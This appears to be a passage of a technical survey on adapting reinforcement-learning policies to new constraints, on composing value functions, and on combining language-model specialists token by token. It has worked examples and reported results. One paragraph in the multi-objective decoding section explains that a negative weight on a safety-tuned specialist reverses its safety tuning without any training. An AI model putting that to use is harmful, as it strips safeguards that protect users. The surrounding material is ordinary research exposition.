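The planner needed about 2,000 laps of data to learn its model of the car and another 100 to update it. After 2,000 laps, residual Q-learning still couldn't complete a lap. With far more training, it violated the rule least, but it drove so cautiously that it lost 12 seconds per lap.

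The planner left the track at the first corner when the log-probability term was removed, and also when the original reward replaced that term. The original reward was not enough because the planner adds it up only over the next 1.5 seconds. By the equation above, α log π_ref is the value of an action minus a constant for the situation, and that value includes consequences far beyond the planner's horizon.

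The planner's tests on four simulated walking and swimming robots give weaker support for the log-probability term. On three of them, w was 0.0001 or less and leaving the term out made almost no difference, so the plans probably stayed close to the old behavior because they started from the old policy's actions. On the fourth, a four-legged robot that had to move sideways as well as forward, w was 0.01, and the term raised the average total reward from 6,104 to 6,847.

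The old log-probabilities can substitute for the old reward only while actions have the same effects as before, because these log-probabilities include predictions of what will happen next. Changing the car's tires tests this condition. With softer tires, GT Sophy's off-course steps rose to 131.5 per lap. Residual-MPPI kept them to 8.3, and to 3.9 after updating its model. The old log-probabilities were evidently still a close enough substitute, though the change in tires was small.

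### Learning the requirement from interventions

Sometimes people can recognize bad behavior but can't write a score for it. *MEREQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) lets a person watch the policy and take control when it does something they dislike. The method assumes the missing reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as being in the right-hand lane. It compares the features in the stretches the person controlled with those the current policy produces in a simulator. If the person spends more time in the right-hand lane than the policy does, the weight on that feature rises. The old reward drops out of this comparison, so the method infers only the new part. It then updates the policy with residual Q-learning. *MEREQ* also treats the early part of each uninterrupted stretch as behavior the person approved of.

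The main comparison was with a method that starts from the old policy but infers the entire reward. These are the average numbers of steps that an expert had to control before interventions fell below 5% of the time:

| Task | Expert | MEReQ | Inferring the entire reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep right on a highway | Simulated | 2,252 | 4,330 |
| Push a bottle near its base | Simulated | 2,342 | 2,976 |
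| Keep right on a highway | Human | 654 | 1,270 |
| Push a bottle near its base, with a real robot arm | Human | 423 | 564 |

MEReQ's advantage is clear in the highway task. It is less clear in the simulated bottle task, where the 95% intervals overlap, and the human tests had only three trials per method. The feature list must also include whatever the person cares about. Without a feature for the height at which the arm touches the bottle, MEReQ could not have learned to push near the base.

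An emergency stop carries even less information, because it doesn't show what the policy should have done instead. In an example from Pronovost and colleagues, a supervisor stops a simulated lander whenever it descends too fast near the ground. A policy that learned only to avoid being stopped stayed away from the ground. When they instead gave each stop a reward of −1 and used residual Q-learning to keep the new policy close to the old one, the lander touched down. This helps only if the old policy has already learned something about landing.

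### When the old policy is a poor guide

The derivation uses the old policy's probabilities for all actions, including those it rarely takes. If α had been 0.1 in the truck example, the old policy would overtake almost every time and move right in about 1 in 500 million decisions. With w = β = 1, the bonus of 3 would raise the chance of moving right to only about 1 in 25 million. Setting w to 0.1 would recover the earlier 67%, but only if the network's log-probabilities were accurate for actions it almost never tried in training. A policy that always takes the same action gives no information about how the other actions compare.

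The assumption doesn't have to hold exactly. MEReQ's highway policy came from DQN, an algorithm that maximizes reward without an entropy bonus, and customization still worked, though the task had only five possible actions and the new preference was simple.

Imitation can cause more serious trouble, because demonstrations cover only some situations. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied networks that output an average action and a spread around it. In a simulated task where a robot hand opens a door, the spread collapsed toward zero away from the demonstrations, where the policy should have been least certain. If two such policies have the same spread and their average actions differ by 0.1, the KL divergence is 0.5 nats for a spread of 0.1 and 5,000 nats for a spread of 0.001. The penalty then forces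 the new policy to copy the original policy's average action in situations where that action is little more than a guess.

This produces huge KL values and gradients during training, followed by slow or unstable learning. Setting a minimum spread prevents the extreme values, but the penalty still pulls the policy toward bad actions. Rudner and colleagues replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose spread grows with distance from the data, and training improved substantially.

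An imitator may also reproduce the demonstrators' mistakes, or make new ones, and its log-probabilities then reward them. In Li and colleagues' parking task, the imitation-trained policy parked successfully only 71% of the time. Customization raised this to 84%, possibly because the boundary rule also guided the car into the space, but that was still far below the 99% reached by customizing the reinforcement-trained policy. On the highway, success fell from 96% to 93% after customization. Li and colleagues warn that the old policy must give good guidance in the situations the new policy reaches, which may differ from those in the demonstrations. They suggest adding obvious parts of the old task, such as avoiding collisions, to the new reward.

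A policy can do well on its original task and still be hard to customize. In one of the Residual-MPPI tests, a running robot had to keep a hind leg joint's angle near zero. The imitation-trained policy earned almost as much reward on the original task as the reinforcement-trained one, but planning reduced its average joint angle only from 0.33 to 0.28, while the reinforcement-trained policy's fell from 0.14 to 0.02. The log-probability term had almost no weight in this test, so the reduction was probably small because the planner searched only close to the old actions. Training with residual Q-learning for four million steps brought the imitation-trained policy's angle down to 0.03.

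Engineers can check for these problems before relying on a customized policy. They can run the method with no new reward and w equal to β, which should reproduce the old policy, so any difference is a training error. They can also use a simulator to make the old policy take its second or third most likely action and then continue normally. If the log-probabilities reflect the old goal, less likely actions should lead to worse results on the parts of the task engineers can measure, such as lap time or collisions. This test should include situations that the customized policy visits often but the old one rarely visited.

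## Combining value functions: exact for alternatives, too optimistic for joint requirements

The previous section added one requirement to one policy by learning what the requirement changes. A developer may instead have a library of policies, each trained for its own requirement and with its own value function. Ten requirements have 1,023 possible combinations, so training a policy for each combination would take far too long. Combining the value functions with a formula would be much easier.

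Value functions can be combined exactly, under certain conditions, when the policy only has to meet one of several requirements. When it has to meet all of them, the usual formula gives values that are too high, and the policy may head for a place where it can meet only one.

### Todorov's composition theorem

In 2009 Todorov proved the exact result for control problems that have a linear Bellman equation. Take several problems with the same passive dynamics p, the same running cost q(x) and the same end states. They differ only in the final cost f_k(x) of stopping at end state x. Let z_k(x) be the desirability of state x in problem k. Now choose positive weights w_k and define a new problem with the final cost

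f(x) = −log Σ w_k exp(−f_k(x))

The theorem states that the new problem's desirability in every state is

z(x) = Σ w_k z_k(x)

The proof starts at the end states, where desirability is exp(−final cost), so the formula holds by the definition of f. At any other state, each z_k satisfies z_k(x) = exp(−q(x)) × Σ p(x′|x) z_k(x′). Multiplying these equations by their weights and adding them shows that the weighted sum satisfies the same equation. The equation has only one solution for given values at the end states, so the weighted sum must be the new problem's desirability.

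The optimal controller follows directly. If u_k(x′|x) is the optimal controller for problem k, the new one is

u(x′|x) = Σ m_k(x) u_k(x′|x), where m_k(x) = w_k z_k(x) / Σ w_j z_j(x)

The combined controller is a mixture of the old controllers, in proportions that change from state to state. Each controller gets more weight in states that have a higher value for its own problem.

Suppose the corridor robot from the section on single actions has a second charging dock at position 0 instead of the staircase. Using this dock carries a penalty of 1, while using the dock at position 4 carries no penalty. The robot already has one controller for reaching only the right dock and another for reaching only the left one. The right-dock controller gets a weight of 1, and the left-dock controller gets exp(−1), about 0.37.

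| Position | Desirability | Share of the right-dock controller | Probability of moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 48% | 65% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 73% | 62% |
| 3 | 0.84 | 89% | 59% |

In this example, the right-dock controller's share is also the probability that the robot ends up at the right dock. Solving the new problem from scratch gives the same numbers.

Todorov also mixed the controllers for two reaching targets in a model of the human arm. The targets were far apart and the final costs rose steeply around them, so the hand went to one target or the other depending on where it started. It could also switch targets if something pushed it during the reach. With closer targets or less steep costs, the same formula produces a controller that aims between them.

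### Building a library of tasks

The corridor has only two end states, so combining its two controllers can solve the problem for any pair of final costs. Larger problems need more components. In *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, Saxe, Earle and Rosman (2016) use the theorem to build a library of solved tasks. They write the exponentiated final rewards of a new task as a weighted sum of those in the library, and the same weights then give the new task's solution. In their example, an arm that has learned to reach individual points can reach for any part of a rectangle without more training. If no exact weights exist, they look for the closest fit.

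Todorov tested how small such a library can be. His problem had 24,520 interior states and 4,163 end states around the edge of a disk, and the final cost specified where the system should leave the disk. Libraries of 40 and 70 components, chosen by a standard matrix approximation, both gave good controllers over most of the disk. Near the edge, the approximate desirability was sometimes negative, and no cost corresponds to a negative desirability.

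A large enough library can solve even a joint requirement on the end state exactly, because it can represent any final cost. But the controllers for the two separate requirements are not enough, because adding two final costs multiplies their exponentials, and the theorem only covers weighted sums of exponentials.

### Why the exact formula means "A or B"

van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, carry the theorem over to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty toward a reference policy. Let Q_k(s,a) be the optimal value of action a in situation s for task k. If the new task's final reward is β log Σ w_k exp(r_k/β), then

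Q(s,a) = β log Σ w_k exp(Q_k(s,a)/β)

This requires actions to have deterministic outcomes, the tasks' rewards to differ only at the end, and no discounting. Todorov's theorem allows random passive dynamics because his controller can set the next state's probabilities directly. For an agent that can only choose actions, random outcomes make the Bellman equation nonlinear again, so the proof fails.

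The weights in this version add up to 1. Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023) prove in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds* that any non-negative weights work, but leave random outcomes as an open question.

The combined reward treats the tasks as alternatives because the largest exponential dominates the sum. Suppose two requirements each have a reward of 10β at the end and a weight of one half. An ending that meets both gets a combined reward of 10β, and one that meets only one still gets 9.3β. Averaging the rewards would give 10β and 5β instead. The exact formula is therefore useful when a robot may use any of several docks, but it adds little reward for meeting a second requirement after the first.

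As β approaches zero, the combined value approaches the maximum of the separate values, and the weights no longer affect it. Van Niekerk and colleagues tested this limit in a small video game with six objects of three colors and two shapes. Each move gave a reward of −0.1, and collecting a correct object gave a reward of 1 and ended the game. They trained one network to collect purple objects and another to collect blue ones. The agent took the shortest path to an object of either color when it used the larger of the two values for each action.

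They also found that learning both goals in a single network can be difficult. A large β made the behavior too random, while a small β tended to make the network lose one of the goals. In another test, with β set to 1, they varied the weights on two objects to control how often the agent collected each one.

### Averaging values for "A and B"

Constraints usually have to hold together. A robot arm should reach its target and avoid the obstacle, not do one or the other. Saxe and colleagues point out that in ordinary reinforcement learning, adding two rewards does not simply add their value functions. Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues (2018), in *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, therefore use an approximation and bound its error. For a combined reward of ½(r₁ + r₂), they use

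Q_avg(s,a) = ½[Q₁(s,a) + Q₂(s,a)]

Each action's probability is then proportional to the square root of the product of its probabilities under the two policies.

If there is only one decision to make, this is exact, because the values are just the rewards. Errors come from later decisions. Q₁ assumes that the agent will do whatever is best for task 1 from then on, and Q₂ assumes the same for task 2. The agent can't do both if the two policies choose different actions.

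The Rényi divergence of order ½ measures this disagreement:

D½(π₁ ‖ π₂) = −2 log Σ √(π₁(a) π₂(a))

It is zero when the policies are identical and infinite when they have no action in common. If V₁ and V₂ are the two soft values of a situation, a line of algebra gives

β log Σ π_ref(a) × exp(Q_avg(a)/β) = ½(V₁ + V₂) − (β/2) D½(π₁ ‖ π₂)

The left side is the soft value when a single policy has to serve both tasks. The average of V₁ and V₂ leaves out the divergence term, so it's too high whenever the policies differ. Applying this step repeatedly gives Haarnoja and colleagues' lemma. If Q* is the true optimal value for the combined reward, then

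Q_avg(s,a) ≥ Q*(s,a) ≥ Q_avg(s,a) − G(s,a)

The gap G satisfies

G(s,a) = γ × average over s′ of [(β/2) D½(π₁ ‖ π₂) + largest G(s′,a′)]

where the divergence is the one in situation s′ and γ discounts later rewards. The lemma in the main text has the full divergence instead of half, but their proof gives this tighter version.

Their theorem then limits how much the agent loses by acting on the averaged values. The value of the averaged policy is at least Q*(s,a) − L(s,a), where

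L(s,a) = γ × average over s′ and a′ of [G(s′,a′) + L(s′,a′)]

and a′ comes from the averaged policy. Disagreement therefore matters most in places the averaged policy is likely to reach. The theorem also favors policies that keep some randomness, since two deterministic policies have an infinite divergence wherever they choose different actions.

Someone adding a constraint usually wants the sum of two scores rather than their average. Because the sum equals the average of the two scores after each is doubled, a developer can double each score when training the separate policies, then average the resulting values. Adding the values of policies trained on the original scores can give a total that is too low. For example, if the reference policy is a fair coin and both tasks give a reward of β for heads, each soft value is 0.62β, for a sum of 1.24β. The true soft value for the two scores together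 is 1.43β, because the penalty for moving away from the reference policy applies only once.

### Pushing objects and stacking blocks

Haarnoja and colleagues first tested averaging on a simulated arm that pushes a cylinder. One policy pushed the cylinder to a given horizontal position and another to a given vertical position. The joint task was to push it to the single point that matched both positions. The table gives the cylinder's final distance from that point for policies trained directly on the joint task and for combined policies.

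| Target | Soft Q-learning: direct | combined | DDPG: direct | combined | NAF: direct | combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom left | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Bottom middle | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Bottom right | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

Soft Q-learning trains policies that keep some randomness, while DDPG and NAF learn a single best action. The spread for soft Q-learning was often as large as the distance, so the results show only that combining value functions did about as well as direct training. Combining was also much faster and needed no new experience. DDPG did well too, although the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover deterministic policies.

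These tasks are unusually easy to combine. If one policy's reward depends only on horizontal position, that reward doesn't favor any vertical position, so the other policy determines the vertical position.

The second test used a real robot arm that had learned to stack Lego blocks. The researchers trained another policy to avoid an obstacle and combined the two. They ran each policy ten times with the obstacle in place:

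| Policy | Successful stacks | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking only | 30% | Hit every time |
| Avoidance only | 0% | Not reported |
| Combined | 100% | Avoided |

This is a large improvement, although ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%. Training had also rewarded the avoidance policy for moving toward the target block, so both policies already tended to move in the same general direction. The stacking policy also still finished the task when people pushed the arm far from its usual path, which suggests that its values stayed useful on the way around the obstacle.

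### A fork that misleads the average

Averaging value functions can fail badly when each task's policy earns its reward in places where the other task gives none. Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019) built tests around this problem in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*. In a simple version, the agent first moves up or down. Down leads to a fork, where one branch gives a reward of 1 for task 1 and 0 for task 2, and the other branch gives the reverse. Up leads to a single place that gives 0.75 for each task. The combined reward is the average of the two task rewards.

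| First move | Best for task 1 | Best for task 2 | Averaged value | True combined value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Down | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Up | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Both policies go down on the first move and differ only at the fork, when it is too late to go up. The averaged values send the agent down for a reward of 0.5, although going up would have earned it 0.75.

We can check this example against the lemma using a β of 0.1 and a reference policy that chooses each available action equally often. The soft value of the fork is 0.931 for each task alone and 0.5 for the combined task. The difference, 0.431, is exactly (β/2) D½ at the fork. The averaged policy goes down 86% of the time, while the optimal policy does so 7.6% of the time. After subtracting the KL penalty, the averaged policy's value is 0.18 below the optimum. The theorem's upper bound on this loss is 0.37, about twice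 the actual loss.

A smaller β makes the error worse, because the averaged policy puts more probability on the wrong move. With a very large β, each policy stays near the reference policy and the divergence at the fork is small. The error therefore depends on both the tasks and how far training moves the separate policies from the reference policy.

The error can also be mild. In van Niekerk and colleagues' game, an agent that averaged the values for "blue" and "square" usually reached the blue square but behaved suboptimally near beige squares, which met only one of the requirements.

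### Generalized policy improvement

Averaging assumes that the agent can follow both policies later, while generalized policy improvement assumes that it will follow only one. For each action, the developer calculates how much combined reward the agent would earn by taking that action now and following each old policy afterward. The agent then uses the highest of these results as the action's value. According to Hunt and colleagues, Barreto and colleagues introduced this method for ordinary reinforcement learning in 2017. Hunt and colleagues extend it to policies with an entropy bonus and prove that the new policy is at least as good as every old one.

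The values can't be too high, because each is what a real policy would earn. In the fork, either old policy earns 0.5 in combined reward after going down, while going up earns 0.75. Generalized policy improvement therefore correctly goes up.

But generalized policy improvement can undervalue an action when a good outcome takes several moves that no old policy would make. Suppose going up leads only to a ledge, where the agent can continue to the shared reward of 0.75 or return to the start, and each move subtracts 0.01. Both old policies would return from the ledge and go down, because each one's own reward of 1 is larger than the shared reward. Going up and then following an old policy earns 0.46, while going down immediately earns 0.48. Generalized policy improvement therefore goes down and misses the route through the ledge to the shared reward, which earns 0.73.

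Hunt and colleagues compared the methods in an 8-by-8 grid, using three pairs of tasks. One pair was easy to do together, and another pulled in opposite directions. The third, a "tricky" pair, had payoffs like those of the fork, with separate rewards in one corner and smaller shared rewards in the opposite corner.

| Tasks | Averaging | Generalized policy improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Left and up | Good | Often misses the chance to do both |
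| Left and right | Poor: doesn't commit to a side | Good |
| Tricky | Poor | Poor |

The tricky pair matters most for constraints, because a policy that obeys a new rule may have to behave unlike any policy in the library.

Generalized policy improvement also requires more information than averaging, because the developer has to know how each old policy performs on the other tasks. Hunt and colleagues estimate this with successor features, which are predictions of total future reward for every task under a given policy. To learn them, the agent has to record rewards for all the tasks during training.

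### Learning the exact correction

Hunt and colleagues also found an exact formula for what averaging leaves out. They allow any combined reward of the form b r₁ + (1 − b) r₂, with b between 0 and 1. The true value is

Q*(s,a) = b Q₁(s,a) + (1 − b) Q₂(s,a) − K(s,a)

and the correction K satisfies

K(s,a) = −βγ × average over s′ of log Σ π₁(a′|s′)^b × π₂(a′|s′)^(1−b) × exp(−K(s′,a′)/β)

In the fork, K is 0.431 for going down and 0 for going up, which restores the correct values. Unlike the lemma's gap, the correction does not assume the agent takes the worst possible route through later disagreements. The formula holds even when actions have random outcomes, and rewards can occur anywhere.

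The researchers call this method divergence correction. It found the optimal policy for all three pairs of tasks in the grid. They also tested it on continuous versions of the tricky task, with a moving point, an arm with five joints, a jumping ball and a four-legged "ant":

- Divergence correction found the shared reward in all four settings, while averaging performed poorly.
- Generalized policy improvement did worse than divergence correction with the point and the arm but usually succeeded with the ball and the ant. Its performance depended noticeably on the size of the entropy bonus.
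- A network trained directly for every value of b succeeded with the point but did not learn a good policy for the ant.

In another ant test, where the two goals were incompatible, divergence correction did as well as generalized policy improvement and much better than averaging. These comparisons used only three or five training runs per method, but averaging failed as the theory predicts.

The correction has to be learned, so combining policies this way requires further training. The agent can learn the correction from the experience it collected for the old tasks, without recording the rewards for both tasks together. That experience has to include the places where the combined policy should go, such as the corner with shared rewards, or the network will have to extrapolate there. The correction depends on the situation, the action and b, and each pair of policies needs its own. Combining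 three or more policies is harder.

Hunt and colleagues tried a shortcut that learns the correction only for b = ½ and multiplies it by 4b(1 − b) for other weights. This would be exact if both policies were Gaussian with the same variance and the correction didn't depend on the action. The shortcut worked almost as well as the full correction except with the moving point. Using the values from generalized policy improvement as a lower limit fixed most of that problem.

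### Corrections and bounds for other combinations

Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, extend the correction to any function f of the rewards. They apply f to the old values, which gives a first guess and a first policy. The difference between this guess and the true values is itself the optimal value function of another task. That task uses the first policy as its reference policy, and its reward is

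κ(s,a) = f(rewards) + γ × average over s′ of V_f(s′) − f(old values)

where V_f is the soft value calculated from the guess. An ordinary learning algorithm can therefore learn the correction. In a small maze with two goals, the correction converged faster than the full value function did. For a single old policy and a new reward, the paper's result is the residual recursion of the previous section with w equal to β.

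The reward κ measures how much the guess is inconsistent with itself after one step. In the fork, the averaged value of going down is 0.931, but the averaged values at the fork imply it should be 0.5. So κ is −0.431 for going down and zero for every other action. A developer with a simulator can calculate κ before any training, and large negative values show where averaging is too optimistic.

Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni use the same quantity, κ, to bound the true value from above and below. The upper bound on an action's value is its one-step estimate plus γ/(1 − γ) times the largest κ anywhere in the problem, and the lower bound uses the smallest κ instead. The bounds are tight when κ is close to zero everywhere. With a γ of 0.95, though, a single κ of −0.43 lowers the lower bound for every action by 8.2. κ is therefore more useful for finding places with large errors than for certifying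 a whole policy.

Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, work out the direction of the error for several ways of combining rewards. Their results allow random outcomes and rewards at any step:

| Combined reward | Combined value | Direction of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | Weighted average of the old values | Never too low |
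| Smallest reward ("and") | Smallest old value | Never too low |
| Largest reward ("or") | Largest old value | Never too high |

Combining requirements by taking the smallest value is still too optimistic at the fork. Both old values for going down are 1, so the smallest is also 1, although the agent is certain to get no reward from one of the tasks. For alternatives, the largest value is exact under van Niekerk and colleagues' conditions as β approaches zero. In general, it can be too low, because an agent may be able to collect rewards from both tasks on one route.

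The paper also bounds how much a policy based on the combined values can lose, but calculating that bound generally requires learning another function. The bounds in the table require no extra training, so a developer can use them to limit the values while training a new policy.

### What this means for prohibitions

We can treat a prohibition as a second task with a reward of 0 for compliance and −∞ for a violation. The soft value of this task is β times the log of the probability that the reference policy complies, so it doesn't depend on how well the compliant continuations do on the main task.

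Suppose a delivery robot can take the east route or the west route. The west route always earns 16β and breaks no rules. On the east route, the robot later chooses between a shortcut that earns 20β and a detour that earns 4β. The reference policy picks each option at a choice with equal probability. When the robot complies with the rules, the combined score is half the task score.

| | Averaged value of going east | True value of going east | Value of going west |
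|---|---|---|---|
| Rule forbids the detour | 9.3β | 9.3β | 8β |
| Rule forbids the shortcut | 9.3β | 1.3β | 8β |

The averaged value is the same in both cases. The task value of going east comes almost entirely from the shortcut, and the rule's value reflects only that the reference policy would comply half the time. The average doesn't depend on whether the compliant half is the one that makes the route worthwhile.

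If the rule forbids the detour, this makes no difference, because the task policy would take the shortcut anyway. If the rule forbids the shortcut, the averaged policy still goes east 79% of the time and then has to take the detour, while the optimal policy goes east only about once in 800 trips. The averaged policy obeys the rule in both cases, but in the second it does the task less well, as happens with the filters that block a violation too late.

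More generally, averaging is safest where the task policy already gives permitted actions high probability and worst where the rule forbids the policy's most likely actions. If the task policy gives permitted actions a total probability of only 1 in 10,000 at some later step, averaging overestimates the value there by at least 4.6β. An overestimate that is the same after every available action cancels out. In the fork and delivery-route examples, it doesn't cancel because it applies to only one of the first moves.

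For a single prohibition, there is an exact alternative when actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting:

value with the rule = task value + β × log(probability that the task policy complies)

This uses the full task score. Both sides are β times the log of the average of exp(task score/β), counting only the trajectories that comply. After going east, the task policy would choose the detour about once in nine million trips, so a rule against the shortcut lowers the value of going east by 16β. If we measured compliance under the reference policy instead, the value would fall by only 0.7β.

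This formula is ordinary reweighting with the task policy as the new reference policy. A developer with one task policy and one rule should therefore estimate compliance from the task policy's behavior rather than train a separate rule policy and average the two. Separate value functions save more work when the same rules apply to many policies, but the developer then has to check for forks. Combining several language model policies one token at a time can lead to the same error.

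## Combining constraints on language and image models

A developer may have one language model tuned to withhold home addresses and another tuned to keep answers short, and want a chatbot that does both. Each is a specialist policy, tuned from the reference policy for a single score. An exact formula combines the specialists' probabilities for complete responses. Errors arise when the system has to apply the formula one token at a time, because the rest of the response is not yet known.

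### The exact product

If specialist k is optimal for its score r_k, the formula from the first section gives

exp(r_k(y)/β) = Z_k × π_k(y) / π_ref(y)

Suppose the developer wants the best policy for the weighted sum w₁r₁ + … + w_n r_n. That policy is proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(weighted sum/β). Substituting the expression above for each score gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × [π₁(y)/π_ref(y)]^w₁ × … × [π_n(y)/π_ref(y)]^w_n

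where ∝ means "is proportional to". The constants Z_k depend only on the prompt, so they disappear into the normalizer. The result is the sequence-level product, which multiplies probabilities for complete responses and normalizes once. It is exact if every specialist is optimal and all of them share the same reference policy and the same β. If specialist k had its own coefficient β_k, its weight becomes w_k β_k/β.

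Multiplying two specialists without dividing by π_ref counts the reference policy twice. Suppose the reference policy writes response A 80% of the time and response B 20% of the time, and two requirements each add β to B's score. The correct policy writes B 65% of the time, but the plain product of the two specialists writes it only 32% of the time. Even if both specialists were unchanged copies of the reference policy, their plain product would cut B from 20% to 6%. With n specialists, omitting the division adds (n − 1)β log π_ref(y) to the score, which favors the responses the reference policy already writes most often.

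If the weights add up to one, the powers of π_ref cancel and the developer can leave the reference policy out. But the result is optimal for an average of the scores, which weakens each constraint. In the first section's example, a penalty of 3β cut violations from 20% to 1.2%. With a weight of ½, the same penalty acts like one of 1.5β and cuts violations only to 5.3%. Keeping two penalties at full strength requires a weight of 1 on each, which gives π₁π₂/π_ref. Strict prohibitions are an exception, because a specialist that never breaks its rule contributes zero for every violation and the same constant for every other response. Any positive weights then give the same policy. For bounds on rates, the developer has to solve for all the weights jointly, as described in the section on target distributions.

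### Multi-objective decoding

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, turned the product into a practical method called multi-objective decoding. Every specialist computes log-probabilities for the next token from the prompt and the text so far. The system takes a weighted average of these for each possible token and adds the token with the highest average to the text. The weights sum to one, so the reference policy doesn't have to run. Users can change the weights with every request, whereas conventional training needs a new run for each set. The specialists must share a tokenizer and all stay in memory.

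The method avoids the normalizer by searching for the single best response instead of sampling. Shi and colleagues prove that the response with the highest product has the highest reference probability among all responses whose combined score reaches some threshold. Picking the best token at each step only approximates that response, because the best next token can lead to poor continuations.

Like multi-objective decoding, the common shortcut of averaging the specialists' parameters needs no training. On a chatbot task with equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, multi-objective decoding achieved 12.8% more overall reward than parameter averaging. It did at least as well as retraining on a summarization task, but retraining was better at balancing harmlessness with humor.

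A second experiment combined a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and one for general quality. The weights in the table are in that order.

| Model or weights | Coding | Math | Reasoning | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 41.7 | 33.0 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| Safety model | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0 |
| General model | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
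| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1 | 44.0 | 53.0 | 0.58 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 22.0 | 48.5 | 55.7 | 0.01 |

The mixture that favored coding beat the coding model on all four measures, but a mixture with nearly equal weights coded worse than any of the three models alone. The exact formula gives no guarantee here, because the models differ in size and don't share a reference policy. A developer who mixes such models has to test each set of weights.

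Weights can also be negative. When Shi and colleagues lowered the weight on a safety specialist from 0 to −4 and raised the weight on a helpfulness specialist to compensate, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9. Someone who can run both models can therefore reverse the safety tuning without training anything.

Related methods apply the same arithmetic to one specialist. DeRa changes the weight on a tuned model to imitate training with a different KL coefficient, so a weight of 2 corresponds to half the original β. Proxy-tuning tunes a small model and adds its log-ratios to the log-probabilities of a larger, untuned one. This avoids tuning the large model but assumes the small model's log-ratios approximate the score well on the large model's text.

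### Why multiplying token by token is biased

Kurennoy and colleagues show the error in a two-token example. Two equally weighted specialists both write 0 as the first token with probability 3/8 and 1 with probability 5/8. After 0, both give two possible second tokens equal probability. After 1, one specialist gives 90% probability to one of these tokens, and the other specialist gives 90% to the other token.

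The token-by-token product sees complete agreement about the first token, so it writes 1 with probability 5/8. The sequence-level product also depends on how much the specialists agree about what follows. We can measure that by multiplying their probabilities for each continuation, each raised to its specialist's weight, and adding up the results:

F(token) = Σ π₁(continuation | token)^w₁ × π₂(continuation | token)^w₂

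| First token | Token-by-token probability | F | Probability × F | Sequence-level probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/8 | 1 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 5/8 | 0.6 | 3/8 | 1/2 |

After 1, F is 2 × √(0.9 × 0.1), or 0.6. Multiplying by F correctly makes the two first tokens equally likely. The token-by-token product leaves F out, so it is too likely to enter branches where the specialists will later disagree.

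The previous section described the same mistake in control problems, where an agent following averaged value functions headed for a fork at which each branch satisfied only one task. Kurennoy and colleagues point out that −β log F is the finite-length version of the divergence correction. In this example, the correction is 0 when the first token is 0 and 0.51β when it is 1. Subtracting it from the averaged value is the same operation, on a log scale, as multiplying the averaged probability by F.

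The token-by-token product is exact when F has the same value for every possible next token, at every point the text can reach. This holds if the specialists disagree only about the first token, because they then agree on all continuations. It also holds if each specialist chooses every token independently of the earlier ones. Neither case is typical of language, where an opening can determine whether two requirements will conflict. If the weights don't add up to one, F includes an extra factor of π_ref(continuation | token) raised to one minus their sum, but the condition is otherwise the same.

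### Two rules with separate predictors

A developer can make this mistake even without specialists, when guiding a single model with learned predictors. Suppose there are two rules, and a predictor for each estimates the probability that the finished text will obey it. The mistake is to multiply the reference policy's token probabilities by both predictions.

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to write token A or token B next. After A, half of its continuations obey only the first rule and the other half obey only the second. After B, 30% obey both rules and the rest obey neither.

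| Next token | First prediction | Second prediction | Product of predictions | Probability that both rules hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

Both predictors are perfectly accurate, yet the product of their predictions picks A 74% of the time, while the correct policy always picks B. Once the text contains A, no later correction can make it satisfy both rules.

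Multiplying the predictions is exact only if the following ratio is the same for every possible next token:

(probability that both rules hold) / (product of the two separate probabilities)

Here the ratio is 0 after A and 3.3 after B. It is always 1 if the rules are independent, meaning that obeying one doesn't change the chance of obeying the other. The ratio is the missing factor F for two specialists that each obey one rule, combined with weights of 1 and 1, so the two procedures are the same calculation.

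One remedy is to train a single predictor on whether a text obeys both rules. If such texts are rare, the developer can keep the first predictor and train the second only on texts that obey the first rule. The second then estimates the chance that a text obeys the second rule given that it obeys the first. That chance is 0 after A and 1 after B, so multiplying the predictions gives the correct 0 and 0.3. The developer has to repeat this training for every combination of rules, which loses some of the convenience of separate predictors.

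### Correcting complete responses

Kurennoy and colleagues analyze a way to correct the bias by choosing among complete responses. It uses numbers that the system already has. When the weights are positive and add up to one, the multiplied probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to at most one before normalization. The sum is exactly one when the specialists agree about the next token, and it gets smaller as they disagree more. Multiplying these sums along a response gives its agreement weight ρ, and

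sequence-level probability ∝ token-by-token probability × ρ

The system generates several responses with the token-by-token product and runs Metropolis–Hastings on them, as in the section on run-time methods, with ρ in place of exp(score/β). Scoring a response requires no further model runs. In the two-token example, ρ is 1 for responses that start with 0 and 0.6 for those that start with 1. The share of responses that start with 1 falls from 62.5% with one candidate to 53.1% with two and 50.8% with three.

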